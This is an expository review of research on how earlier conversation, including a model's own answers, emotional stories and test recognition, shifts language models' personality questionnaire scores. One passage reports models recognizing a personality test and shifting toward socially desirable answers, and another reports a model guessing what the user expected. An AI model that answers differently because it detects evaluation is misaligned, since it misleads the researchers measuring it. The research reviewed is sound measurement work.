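# How prior conversation changes language models' answers to personality questionnaires

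## How a conversation can enter a questionnaire answer

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Since about 2022, researchers have given these models personality questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, scored the answers by the usual rules, and reported the results as profiles, describing a model as agreeable or a little anxious, for example. Most of them asked each question in a new session, with no earlier conversation. But people usually exchange many messages with a chatbot, and a model that answers the questionnaire forty messages into a conversation often scores differently than it does in a new session.

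Researchers have tested whether a model's questionnaire answers change after its own previous answers, frightening stories, chats with cheerful or cynical users, discussion of what the model is, and conversations that were simply long. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) calls testing in fresh sessions the "Disney World test" because it leaves out the history that shapes answers in real use. Most of the experiments used models released between 2023 and 2025, and the reported numbers are for those models.

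### Items, scales and scores

Most of the questionnaires measure the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality: openness (imagination, curiosity), conscientiousness (order, thoroughness), extraversion (talkativeness, assertiveness), agreeableness (kindness, readiness to forgive) and neuroticism (worry, touchiness). Some versions score the last trait in the opposite direction and call it emotional stability. UBC Sauder's *Five Item Personality Inventory (FIPI)* describes the two as polar opposites, so a rise in neuroticism is the same finding as a fall in emotional stability.

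A questionnaire is a list of short statements, called items, such as "Love to help others". In *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022) put each statement into the second person and had the model choose one of five options, from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". Other researchers have the model reply with a digit from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Both methods collect self-reports, in which the model rates itself.

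Some items are reverse-worded. For example, agreeing with "Don't talk a lot" counts against extraversion. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection from which many of these items come, numbers answers from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate"). An answer r scores r on an ordinary item and 6 − r on a reverse-worded one. The trait score is the sum or average of the scores for all of that trait's items.

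Reverse-worded items help identify models that answer without taking in the statement. Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, found that the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, chose "very accurate" for every item. After the reverse-worded items were flipped, 56% of its item scores were 5 and 44% were 1. When the order of the options was reversed, it chose "very inaccurate" for every item, presumably because it always took the first option. Its scores with the original order average about 3.2, which looks like a moderate personality even though the answers reflect no personality. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues also report the standard deviation of item scores within each trait. BART, another early model, averaged 3.00 on openness with a standard deviation of 2.00, which on a 1–5 scale is possible only when half the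 scores are 1 and half are 5. The standard deviation for people is about 1.

Four instruments recur in the experiments. The BFI-44, or Big Five Inventory, has 44 items. In the scoring key in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)*, extraversion is the sum of eight items and agreeableness the sum of nine, so a sum of 30 means something different for each trait. The 50-item IPIP markers have ten items per trait, so sums range from 10 to 50. The Machine Personality Inventory, which Jiang and colleagues assembled mostly from IPIP items, has 120 items in its usual form and yields averages from 1 to 5. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) lists the NEO-FFI, by the psychologists Costa and McCrae, among the standard Big Five instruments.

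### Why earlier text matters

A model's weights, the numbers learned in training, do not change during a chat, but its input does. Each time the user writes something, the chat program passes the model the whole transcript, which contains the operator's instructions, the user's messages, and the model's own replies. The model uses this transcript to compute a probability for every possible continuation. Its answer to a questionnaire item is therefore a draw from P(answer | prior context, item), the probability of each answer given the item and everything before it. Sandhan and colleagues write this as r_t = f(q_t, H_{t−1}), where H_{t−1} is the list of earlier questions and answers.

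Suppose a model with no prior conversation answers "4" with probability 0.55 and "3" with probability 0.45, and a gloomy conversation swaps the two probabilities. The expected score drops by a tenth of a point, from 3.55 to 3.45. But many experimenters set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to 0, so the model always gives its most probable answer. They would record a drop of a full point, from 4 to 3. The same setting can also hide a shift. If the probability of "4" fell from 0.95 to 0.55, the recorded answer would still be 4.

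A score shift thus reflects a change in the conditions under which the model answers. The stored model does not change, and a new session restores the old conditions. Cold scores also depend on conditions, because cold administration still frames the questions, only with a short frame that does not vary. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) opened every cold question by telling the model that it was taking part in a psychological evaluation, must reply with a single digit and should not overthink.

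Psychologists can usually ignore earlier conversation when they give people questionnaires. The questionnaires assume that a chat about chess, for example, has little effect on what people say they value in life. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) argues that this assumption fails for many language models, and that asking a model many questions in one minimal setting therefore reveals little about how it behaves in use. The paper accepts that a model told to play Gandalf should answer differently, but holds that a model's answers should not change because the user first asked for a joke.

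### The before-and-after experiment

In the basic experiment, the researcher gives the model the questionnaire with no prior conversation and computes its trait scores, then repeats the questionnaire with a conversation in the input and subtracts the first score for each trait from the second. Xing, Niu and Srivastava (2025), in *Chameleon LLMs*, did this with the 50 IPIP markers and a twenty-turn conversation, with ten turns from the chatbot and ten from a second model that played a user.

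If a researcher asks a model the questionnaire items one after another in a single session, its earlier answers become part of the context for later ones, and the measured difference mixes the effect of the conversation with the effect of the questionnaire itself. Xing and colleagues avoided this in the first test by putting each item in a separate call. Kovač and colleagues avoided it after the conversation by giving the model each item as the last message of its own copy of the chat.

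The example below shows the arithmetic with the ten extraversion items of the IPIP markers. The answers are invented, on a scale from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate), first with no prior conversation and then after a cheerful one.

| Item | Wording | Cold answer | Cold score | Later answer | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | ordinary | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Don't talk a lot | reversed | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
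| Feel comfortable around people | ordinary | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Keep in the background | reversed | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Start conversations | ordinary | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Have little to say | reversed | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Talk to a lot of different people at parties | ordinary | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Don't like to draw attention to myself | reversed | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Don't mind being the center of attention | ordinary | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
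| Am quiet around strangers | reversed | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum | | 28 | 30 | 29 | 37 |

The trait score rises from 30 to 37, or from 3.0 to 3.7 when averaged over the ten items, so a shift of 7 points in a study that reports sums equals a shift of 0.7 in a study that reports averages. Without the flipping, the answers add up to 28 and 29, and the effect almost disappears.

Reverse-worded items cancel a general shift toward agreement only when a trait has about as many of them as ordinary items. Suppose a conversation makes the model agree one point more with every statement, and no answer was already at the maximum of 5. Extraversion has five items of each kind, so its score stays the same. Emotional stability, in the same questionnaire, has two ordinary items ("Am relaxed most of the time") and eight reversed ones ("Worry about things"), so its score falls by six points. The model would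 look more anxious, although it had only become more inclined to agree. A researcher can check for this by computing the shift separately for the two kinds of item.

### Four results that all go by the name of instability

The most familiar change is in the mean. The average trait score after the conversation is higher or lower than the cold score, as in the table.

The spread between runs can widen while the mean stays the same. For example, answers of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1, 5, 1, 5 both average 3. Tosato and colleagues asked each model the same questions 250 times in different orders and calculated the standard deviation of its answers to each question. It stayed above 0.3 points even in models with more than 400 billion weights. The spread of a trait score, which averages several items, also depends on whether the errors on those items are related. With eight items, a standard deviation of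 0.3 per item would shrink to about 0.1 if the errors were independent and remain 0.3 if they all moved together.

To study ranking, Kovač and colleagues had models play a set of characters, scored each character after conversations on different topics, and correlated the characters' order in one setting with their order in another. Their questionnaire measures values such as tradition and benevolence, not the Big Five. A topic that raised every character's score by half a point would change the mean scores but not the ranking. Characters can also trade places without changing the average.

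To measure how closely a chatbot's personality score follows the user's, Xing and colleagues correlated the user's trait score with the shift in the chatbot's score across 1,000 simulated conversations per model. This correlation can reveal changes that the mean shift hides. If half the users were warm and raised the chatbot's agreeableness score by four points, while the other half were cynical and lowered it by four, the mean shift would be zero but the correlation would be strong. A researcher who looked only at the mean would wrongly report that the model was stable, even though its score had changed with every user.

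### Trait and state

A trait is a lasting tendency, while a state is a passing condition. *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić, 2024) uses a dictionary definition of personality as a "relatively stable, consistent, and enduring internal characteristic". Trait questionnaires are worded to match this definition. For example, the sample instructions for the IPIP markers tell people to describe themselves as they generally are now. A state scale asks about the present moment, such as how tense someone feels right now.

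A state anxiety scale is meant to give a higher score to someone who has just read an account of a car crash. So when a model's state anxiety score rises after a frightening story, the scale is working as intended. The rise is not evidence that the model's character is unstable or that the model feels anything. A drop in its trait conscientiousness score after the same story would be more surprising.

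The distinction between states and traits is harder to apply to a model than to a person. A person's fright wears off and their life continues, whereas a model's equivalent lasts as long as the frightening text is in the input and still affects the answers, and it ends with the session. The nearest thing a model has to a trait may be whatever stays similar across many different conversations, which a single score taken without prior conversation cannot show.

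### Retest noise

A model's answers to the same questionnaire can differ between two runs even with no conversation in between. Bodroža and colleagues gave seven models the same set of questionnaires twice, five days apart, after telling each model to pretend to be human. They tested GPT-3 in December 2022 and the other six in June 2024. Llama 3's answers showed at least fair agreement between the two runs on 17 of 21 scales, GPT-4's on six and Gemini's on five. For GPT-4's extraversion, on a newer version of the Big Five Inventory, agreement was no better than chance. They conclude that a model's profile should be interpreted only after its answers have proved stable, and the same caution applies to any shift in that profile.

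The standard deviation of the trait score over repeated runs is a better basis for judging a shift than their measure of agreement, because it is in the same points as the shift. Their measure compares the two sets of answers item by item, and it fails when a model gives every item of a scale the same answer, as GPT-3 did on one scale, however repeatable that answer is. If the standard deviation of the score is σ, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4σ. If σ is 1 point on the 10–50 scale, the invented rise of 7 points is far larger than chance would produce. If σ is 4, the difference has a standard deviation of 5.7, and a rise of 7 could easily occur by chance.

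The noise also has to be measured at the temperature used in the experiment. Sandhan and colleagues ran the 120-item inventory three times at temperature 0, with no prior conversation and nothing altered. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B gave identical answers to every item in all three runs, and GPT-4 Turbo did so on 84% of items. When the three runs instead used temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical answers on only 40% of items.

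Xing and colleagues used a sampling temperature of 0.7. In their simulated conversations, the chatbots' shifts had standard deviations between 4.4 and 5.6 points, depending on the trait. Some of that variation must be retest noise, but we can't tell how much because the main text gives no comparison figure for a chatbot that takes the test twice with no conversation in between. They also found that the chatbot's first score was among the best predictors of its shift. Noise alone would produce some of that relationship, because a chatbot that happens to score high the first time will tend to score lower the second time regardless of the conversation. The correlation they found between the chatbot's shift and the user's character is more reliable. They assigned the characters at random, so chance variation in the chatbot's answers would not be systematically related to them and would make the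 correlation look weaker than it is.

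## The model's own earlier questionnaire answers

The simplest prior context is the questionnaire itself. If a researcher asks all the items of a 120-item questionnaire in one session, the model answers the first with no prior context and the last after 119 earlier questions and answers. In the formula from Sandhan and colleagues, r_t = f(q_t, H_{t−1}), the history H_{t−1} then contains only questionnaire items and the model's answers to them. In cold administration, the history is empty for every item.

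At temperature 0, shuffling the questionnaire doesn't change a model's answers if it sees each item without conversation history, because each answer depends only on its own item. With history, shuffling changes what comes before each item and can therefore change the answer. Tosato and colleagues note that shuffling added variability only when the model could see the earlier exchanges. The spread they measured over 250 item orders therefore comes from differences in the preceding questions and answers.

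### Agreement between runs in CAPE

Sandhan and colleagues gave the 120-item Machine Personality Inventory to seven models, both cold and with the full history of earlier items. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google, Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, and three Llama models from Meta with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. The researchers then varied five features of the test, one at a time, with three versions of each:

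- the temperature (0.5, 1 and 1.5)
- the wording of the options ("Strongly agree", "Completely Aligned", "Perfectly Compatible")
- the order of the options
- the instruction
- the wording of the item ("Worry about things" became "Stress over issues")

Each set of three versions produced three runs, with the items always in the same order and the temperature at 0 unless temperature was the feature being tested.

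Their simplest measure is the total agreement rate, the percentage of items that received the same score in all three runs. If 60 of the 120 items did, the rate is 50%. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 count as disagreement, just as 1, 3 and 5 do. The table gives the rates for three of the five features.

| Model | Option order, cold | Option order, with history | Instruction, cold | Instruction, with history | Item wording, cold | Item wording, with history |
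|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.67 | 59.17 | 25.83 | 20.83 | 71.67 | 60.00 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 45.00 | 90.83 | 52.50 | 32.50 | 54.17 | 85.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.67 | 40.83 | 45.83 | 65.83 | 57.50 | 65.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.17 | 43.33 | 25.83 | 32.50 | 28.33 | 65.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.33 | 25.83 | 39.17 | 16.67 | 55.00 | 50.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.50 | 35.83 | 13.33 | 76.67 | 46.67 | 73.33 |
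| Llama 3.1 405B | 54.17 | 66.67 | 43.33 | 43.33 | 54.17 | 63.33 |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, history raised the number of items with full agreement from 14 to 71 when the option order changed, but lowered it from 31 to 25 when the instructions changed. Across all 35 comparisons (five features for each of seven models), history raised the agreement rate in 26, lowered it in eight and left one unchanged. Three of the eight falls were for Llama 3.1 8B. Each rate comes from only three runs, so the small differences may be chance, but the rise from 14 items to 71 is unlikely to be.

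Sandhan and colleagues excluded one large model, DeepSeek-R1, from this comparison because its behaviour was so unpredictable. DeepSeek-R1 writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. They report that it sometimes tried to match its earlier answers and sometimes to guess what the user expected. Its agreement rate was 64.17% without history and 14.17% with it, so including it would have weakened the finding that history makes answers more consistent.

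They also propose a measure called trajectory consistency, which compares the pattern of scores across the questionnaire. For each run, they smooth the 120 scores with a four-item moving average, subtract the run's mean and divide by its standard deviation. They then fit a curve with an uncertainty band. Trajectory consistency is the width of the region where the three runs' bands overlap, divided by the width the bands cover together, averaged over the questionnaire and scaled so that identical runs score 100.

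Because of the subtraction, a run whose scores are all one point higher looks identical to the others. The measure also ranks some results oddly. When GPT-3.5 Turbo took the same cold test three times, 86.67% of items agreed fully and trajectory consistency was 28.34. With three different option wordings, only 11.67% agreed fully, but trajectory consistency was higher, at 39.08. The agreement rate is easier to interpret, so it is the main measure here.

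### Which profiles moved

When its earlier answers stay in the conversation, a model can answer more consistently and still have a different trait profile from the one it has without them. Sandhan and colleagues subtracted each item's score without history from its score with history, giving a difference between −4 and 4. Of the four models they describe, Gemini 1.5 Flash had the smallest differences, followed by Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trait profiles of the two OpenAI models also changed the most.

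All the models normally chose option (c), "neither accurate nor inaccurate", for only two or three of the 120 items. To test how much the answers depended on the history, the researchers replaced every earlier answer with (c) before asking the next item. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to (c) completely, and the OpenAI models chose it for 30 to 35 items.

Sandhan and colleagues conclude that the OpenAI models still draw on an intrinsic personality, whereas the other two models answer purely from history. The test shows that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo usually did not repeat a planted letter, but it does not identify what produced their other answers, so it does not establish an intrinsic personality.

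The two models that copied most had the profiles that moved least, possibly because a model's real history, unlike the false one, mixes high and low answers, so there is no single letter to repeat. The item-order test fits this explanation. When the researchers grouped the items by trait, which makes neighbouring answers more alike, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted most. The OpenAI models kept similar profiles whether the order was random, grouped by trait or rotated through the traits.

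An earlier test gave the same result for GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) compared the original order of the BFI-44, one fixed shuffle and a hundred random shuffles. No trait average moved by more than 0.17 points, and there were no significant differences.

Individual answers can change even when their average stays steady. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) tested pairs of survey questions in both orders. For one pair, the order changed the answer probabilities for the two questions by 0.39 each, in opposite directions. If two such questions measured the same trait, the changes would cancel and the trait score would stay the same.

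### Earlier answers as examples to imitate

Language models can pick up a pattern from a few examples in their input and continue it. Researchers use this ability, called in-context learning, when they put worked examples before a question. A questionnaire history has the same form as a list of worked examples, with each statement followed by a letter. Sandhan and colleagues argue that in-context learning is why history makes runs agree. As they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo more of its most recent question–answer pairs, the pattern of its scores moved steadily toward the one it produced with the full history.

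Imitation can increase agreement between runs while making the profile worse. The invented answers below are for six agreeableness items, rated on the usual 1–5 scale and worded differently in each of three runs.

| Item | Wording | Cold answers, runs 1–3 | Answers with history, runs 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am interested in people | ordinary | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Insult people | reversed | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 2 |
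| Sympathize with others' feelings | ordinary | 5, 4, 5 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Am not interested in other people's problems | reversed | 2, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Have a soft heart | ordinary | 4, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Feel little concern for others | reversed | 1, 1, 2 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Items with full agreement | | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Average trait score | | 4.56 | 3.28 |

The first row is the same in both columns because the first item has no history. From the third item on, the model repeats the 4 it began with, even on reversed items, where a 4 counts as a 2. The agreement rate rises from 17% to 83%, and the model goes from very agreeable to roughly neutral. A researcher who looked only at the agreement between the three runs would not notice this shift. The cold trait scores were already steady (4.5, 4.5 and 4.67) because the small disagreements between items averaged out.

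If models do imitate in this way, they should handle opposite statements badly. Sandhan and colleagues checked 38 pairs of items that mean nearly the same, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others", and 73 pairs that contradict each other, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". The models were consistent on similar pairs but struggled with contradictory ones. Part of this gap may come from the scoring rule, which divides low answers from high ones at 2.5. A neutral 3 counts as high, so a model that answers 3 to everything passes every similar pair and fails every contradictory one.

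The early answers a model copies may have little to do with the content of the items. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models questions from a United States census survey and shuffled the answer options. Every model favoured whichever option was labelled "A", and the preference was especially strong in models with a few billion weights or fewer. In a personality questionnaire where "A" means "very accurate", a small model might answer "A" to the first item for that reason alone, and it would then answer each later item with an example of agreement already in the conversation.

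Earlier questions can also affect later answers even when the model isn't imitating its previous answers. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, with a new session for each batch. When they raised the batch size from one item to twenty, GPT-4's neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02 and its conscientiousness rose from 3.25 to 4.20. All five traits moved toward the socially desirable end, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. They attribute this to the model recognizing from several items that it is taking a personality test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognized that they came from a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey, with one item in the prompt, had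 about the same effect as showing it five items.

The model may have recognized that it was taking a test, which could explain some of the profile shifts in CAPE, because the basic prompt there did not mention a test. Test recognition cannot explain why falsified answers changed later ones, since the questions stayed the same and only the answer letters differed. Test recognition and the influence of earlier answers probably operate together. Salecha and colleagues could not separate them either, because a model that answers twenty items in one reply already has its earlier answers in its input when it writes the later ones. A better experiment would keep the earlier questions in the history and remove the answers.

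In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), researchers asked models questions with correct answers, then gave them advice and let them change their answers. Models kept their first answer more often when it was visible in the input. But how often they changed it also depended on whether it was correct, so they were still taking the question into account rather than only copying. Personality items have no correct answer, so a model's earlier answers may influence its later ones more.

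Newer models also give too much weight to their own earlier text, at least in ordinary tasks. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on real conversations about coding, mathematics and other subjects. In one example, a user asked for code that displayed data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model introduced a bug by carrying over a setting that applied only to the old method, but it wrote correct code when its earlier reply was removed. Removing all earlier replies modestly reduced quality overall, so a model's own words are often useful too.

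*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) states that when a user explains a task bit by bit, a model is on average less likely to answer correctly if its input includes its own earlier replies than if it includes only the user's messages. An early misreading stays in the input and keeps influencing later replies even after the user has corrected it.

The influence of one survey answer on the next varies a great deal. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that it differs between models, between releases with different post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant), and between system prompts, the operator's standing instructions. The researchers could weaken this influence with an ablation, which disables part of a model's internal computation. In some models, however, the ablation also changed the answers to questions asked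 alone, which it was meant to preserve.

### Spread with and without history in PERSIST

Tosato and colleagues tested the same kind of history on many more models, with a different measure, as part of their PERSIST test framework. They gave 23 models the BFI-44 and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire about manipulativeness, grandiosity and callousness. Qwen3 235B, one of the 23 models, reworded each item 100 times, and two of the researchers checked and improved the rewordings. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, so any spread in the answers came from the wording or the history. For each question they calculated the standard deviation of the answers across runs, once with each item in its own session and once with the earlier items and answers included in the conversation.

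History greatly increased the spread in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion weights and reduced it in the four larger models. The rank correlation between a model's size and the change in its spread was −0.512 (p = 0.0126), so the spread tended to increase less or decrease more in larger models.

Only four models, from two companies, support the finding that history makes large models' answers steadier: Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and 405 billion weights, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion and Qwen3 with 235 billion. The paper reports p < 0.001 for this group, but a signed-rank test on four models cannot produce a p-value below 0.125, even if all four change in the same direction. The test must therefore treat individual questions as its data points. The result is good evidence that these four models became steadier on many questions, but it provides very little evidence about whether other large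 models would.

The instructions also differed slightly between the two conditions. With history, only the first item came with the opening text about a psychological evaluation, and later items came with a shorter message that thanked the model and asked it to continue. The opening text makes it less likely that earlier items changed the answers by revealing that the model was taking a psychological test, since every model was told this from the start, with or without earlier items.

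Imitation can explain a wider spread of answers as easily as a narrower one. Suppose the first item's wording leads half the runs to answer 4 and the other half to answer 2, and every run would answer 3 to each of the next ten items without any history. Those ten items would then have no spread. But if each run copies its first answer, all ten items have a standard deviation of 1. In the invented table, all three runs started with a 4, so copying narrowed the spread.

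### Whether the two experiments conflict

In CAPE, Sandhan and colleagues conclude that history makes answers more consistent, while in PERSIST, Tosato and colleagues found that it made most of their models less consistent. Much of the disagreement disappears when the same condition is compared. The history experiment in PERSIST varied only the wording of the items, and CAPE included that condition too. Both papers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B. In CAPE, agreement across reworded items fell with history from 55.00% to 50.83% for the 8B model and rose from 54.17% to 63.33% for the 405B model. These changes match the directions that PERSIST found for small and large models, although the 8B model's fall amounts to only five items.

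CAPE's largest gains in consistency came from conditions that the PERSIST history experiment did not include, such as a new order or wording of the answer options. A model may therefore use its earlier answers to interpret the scale consistently, while its answers still vary more when the statements change.

History can also raise both the agreement rate and the standard deviation, making a model look more consistent by the first measure and more variable by the second. Suppose a model without history answers an item with 3 or 4, each half the time. Three runs then match with probability 0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.5. With history, it answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 1 in the tenth. Three runs now match with probability 0.73, and the standard deviation is 0.9. Researchers need the agreement rate to estimate how often a user will get the usual answer, but they need the standard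 deviation if rare, extreme answers matter.

### Consistency against accuracy

Neither measure shows whether the answers are right, because that requires comparing them with something outside the model. When models simulate human respondents, their answers can be compared with real survey data. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, trained two models with about 8 and 9 billion weights on real answers to a values survey and a survey of teachers. One version answered each question separately. Another saw the simulated person's earlier answers, in a fixed order.

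The version with earlier answers was much better at reproducing how a person's answers go together. On the values survey, for countries absent from the training data, the larger model's error in Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this, fell from 0.493 to 0.089. But its estimates of the share of people who chose each option became less accurate, with an error of 0.045 instead of 0.014 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Accuracy on individual questions fell in 11 of the 12 settings tested. The two versions were also trained differently, so seeing earlier answers may not explain the whole difference.

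Sandhan and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo to play 32 fictional characters, from *Harry Potter*, *The Big Bang Theory* and other works, whose Big Five traits people had already rated. With the models' earlier answers in the conversation, full agreement between runs of the BFI-44 rose from 34.78% to 51.03% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 34.57% to 48.07% for GPT-4 Turbo. The average error against the human ratings fell only slightly, from 6.94 to 6.45 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 6.67 to 6.42 for GPT-4 Turbo, while random answers had an error of 8.21. On the researchers' own measure of alignment with people, the best result was 68.93 and random answers scored 67.44, so the measure barely separates good portrayals from random answers.

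History therefore made the characters considerably more consistent and slightly more accurate. This result does not show which profile better represents a model playing no character, because the researchers had no human ratings of the default assistant to compare with its two profiles.

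## Emotional stories, topics and described situations placed before the questionnaire

A model's earlier answers closely resemble the questionnaire item that follows them, but most of what people send a chatbot does not. Researchers have therefore put other kinds of text before the items: accounts of fear and violence, encyclopedia paragraphs, short chats about chess, and statements that the model has just lost its job. Most researchers put each item in a separate prompt that repeated the text, so the model's earlier answers could not add to the effect.

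### Anxious text before an anxiety scale

Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, used the State-Trait Inventory for Cognitive and Somatic Anxiety (STICSA). It has 21 items, such as "I feel agonized over my problems", each with four answer options from "almost never" to "almost always", so average scores run from 1 to 4. They began with twelve models from 2023 or earlier and set the temperature to 0.

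Before adding any text, they checked which models gave usable scores. They ran the scale with its four answer options in all 24 possible orders and dropped any model whose average score had a variance of 0.4 or more across the orders. They also reworded every item and kept a model only if its answers to the original and reworded items had a correlation above 0.5. Six models passed: OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1, Google's PaLM 2, and Falcon-40B-instruct, an open model. GPT-4 passed easily, with a variance of 0.035 and a correlation of 0.78. Falcon only just passed, with a variance of 0.390 and a correlation of 0.514. Claude 2 failed because its answers to the two wordings had a correlation of only 0.11.

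The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe, in about 100 words, something that made them feel anxious. For the neutral texts, they asked for a fact. They collected ten replies of each kind, including an anxious one about a fear of public speaking and a neutral one about how an American chef invented the chocolate chip cookie. They then put the request and the reply before each STICSA item. All six models received the same texts, so for most of them, another model had written the reply.

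All six models scored higher after the anxious texts than after the neutral ones. Four also scored clearly higher than they did with no text. Their t-values were above 4.71, so the differences were far larger than the noise, but t-values don't give the size of the differences in points. GPT-3 and Falcon averaged slightly lower after anxious text than with no text (3.09 versus 3.14 for GPT-3, and 3.16 versus 3.21 for Falcon).

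GPT-3 and Falcon scored higher after anxious text than after neutral text, but no higher than with no text at all. The neutral facts must therefore have lowered their scores, and comparing only with neutral text would have made it look as if the anxious text had raised them. The researchers suggest that anxious text did not raise these scores because they were already the highest, although 3.2 on a scale that ends at 4 leaves some room to rise. GPT-3 and Falcon were also the only two models without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage that uses people's preferences to shape a model's replies.

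The models answered the trait version of the STICSA, and a trait score should not change because of 100 words about job interviews. The rise in four models therefore casts more doubt on the questionnaire than a rise on a state scale would.

But the anxious texts were written as if the model were describing its own anxiety. In the prompt, a user asks what makes the model anxious, and the reply describes, for example, a paralysing fear of public speaking. The next question asks how anxious the model is. A model that merely keeps its answers consistent with that reply would report more anxiety, much as some models in the CAPE experiment copied answers that the researchers had planted. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that their first-person texts differ from encountering another person's anxiety.

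### Biased answers after the same texts

The researchers also tested whether the texts changed answers to questions unrelated to anxiety, using a benchmark of ambiguous questions. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the model must say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The researchers counted either other answer as biased, including "the grandson", which goes against the stereotype. Their measure therefore reflects how often a model guesses, and only partly whether its guesses follow stereotypes.

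They asked for further texts about things that made the models "a little", "moderately" and "very" anxious, for a total of 40 anxious texts. They then put texts before 30 questions in each of five categories: age, gender, nationality, socio-economic status, and race or ethnicity. They used a regression to estimate how the odds of a biased answer changed with the type of text and with the STICSA score the text had produced in the same model.

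Compared with no text, the coefficient was 0.62 for anxious text and 0.71 for neutral text. The regression models the log odds of a biased answer, so anxious text multiplied the odds by e^0.62 ≈ 1.9 and neutral text by e^0.71 ≈ 2.0. If the STICSA score stayed the same, a model that gave biased answers to 30% of the questions with no text would give them to about 44% after anxious text and 47% after neutral text. The coefficient for the STICSA score was 0.08 (p = 0.02), so each additional unit raised the odds by about 8%.

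Most of the increase in bias therefore came from adding any text, including a paragraph about cookies. Anxious content added much less. The researchers point out that the neutral texts may also have encouraged guessing, because each one answered a request for a fact and so made the conversation look like a test of knowledge.

Higher STICSA scores went with more biased answers in four of the six models. GPT-4 and Claude 1 did not show this link, and they gave fewer than half as many biased answers as the others. OpenAI has said that the benchmark accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, so GPT-4 may have learned the correct answers. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the same happened with Claude 1. Falcon gave biased answers to 95% of the questions even with no text before them, which left almost no room for an increase.

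### Trauma narratives and relaxation exercises

In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) used the state part of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, on which scores should change after frightening text. It has 20 items, such as "I am tense", rated from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very much so"), so total scores run from 20 to 80. In people, a score up to 37 means little or no anxiety and 45 or more means high anxiety. They tested only a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and told it to answer for its "current state".

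With no text before the questionnaire items, GPT-4 averaged 30.8 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 3.96. The temperature was 0, so the variation came mainly from the random order of the answer options. The researchers then put a first-person account of a traumatic experience, about 300 words long, before each item. They wrote five accounts with GPT-4's help and ran each five times. The average rose by 37 points to 67.8, an increase of more than nine times the original standard deviation.

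In a third condition, a relaxation exercise of about 300 words followed the account. The researchers adapted five exercises from a mindfulness programme for veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder and tested each one with each of the five accounts. In the table, each score after an account comes from five runs, and the last two columns summarise the scores for the five exercises.

| Account | Score after the account | Average after an exercise | Lowest and highest |
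|---|---|---|---|
| Road accident | 61.6 | 40.2 | 34–49 |
| Ambush | 65.0 | 41.8 | 37–53 |
| Natural disaster | 71.4 | 43.6 | 31–53 |
| Attack by a stranger | 63.6 | 39.2 | 31–46 |
| Military | 77.2 | 61.6 | 45–70 |
| All five | 67.8 | 45.3 | 31–70 |

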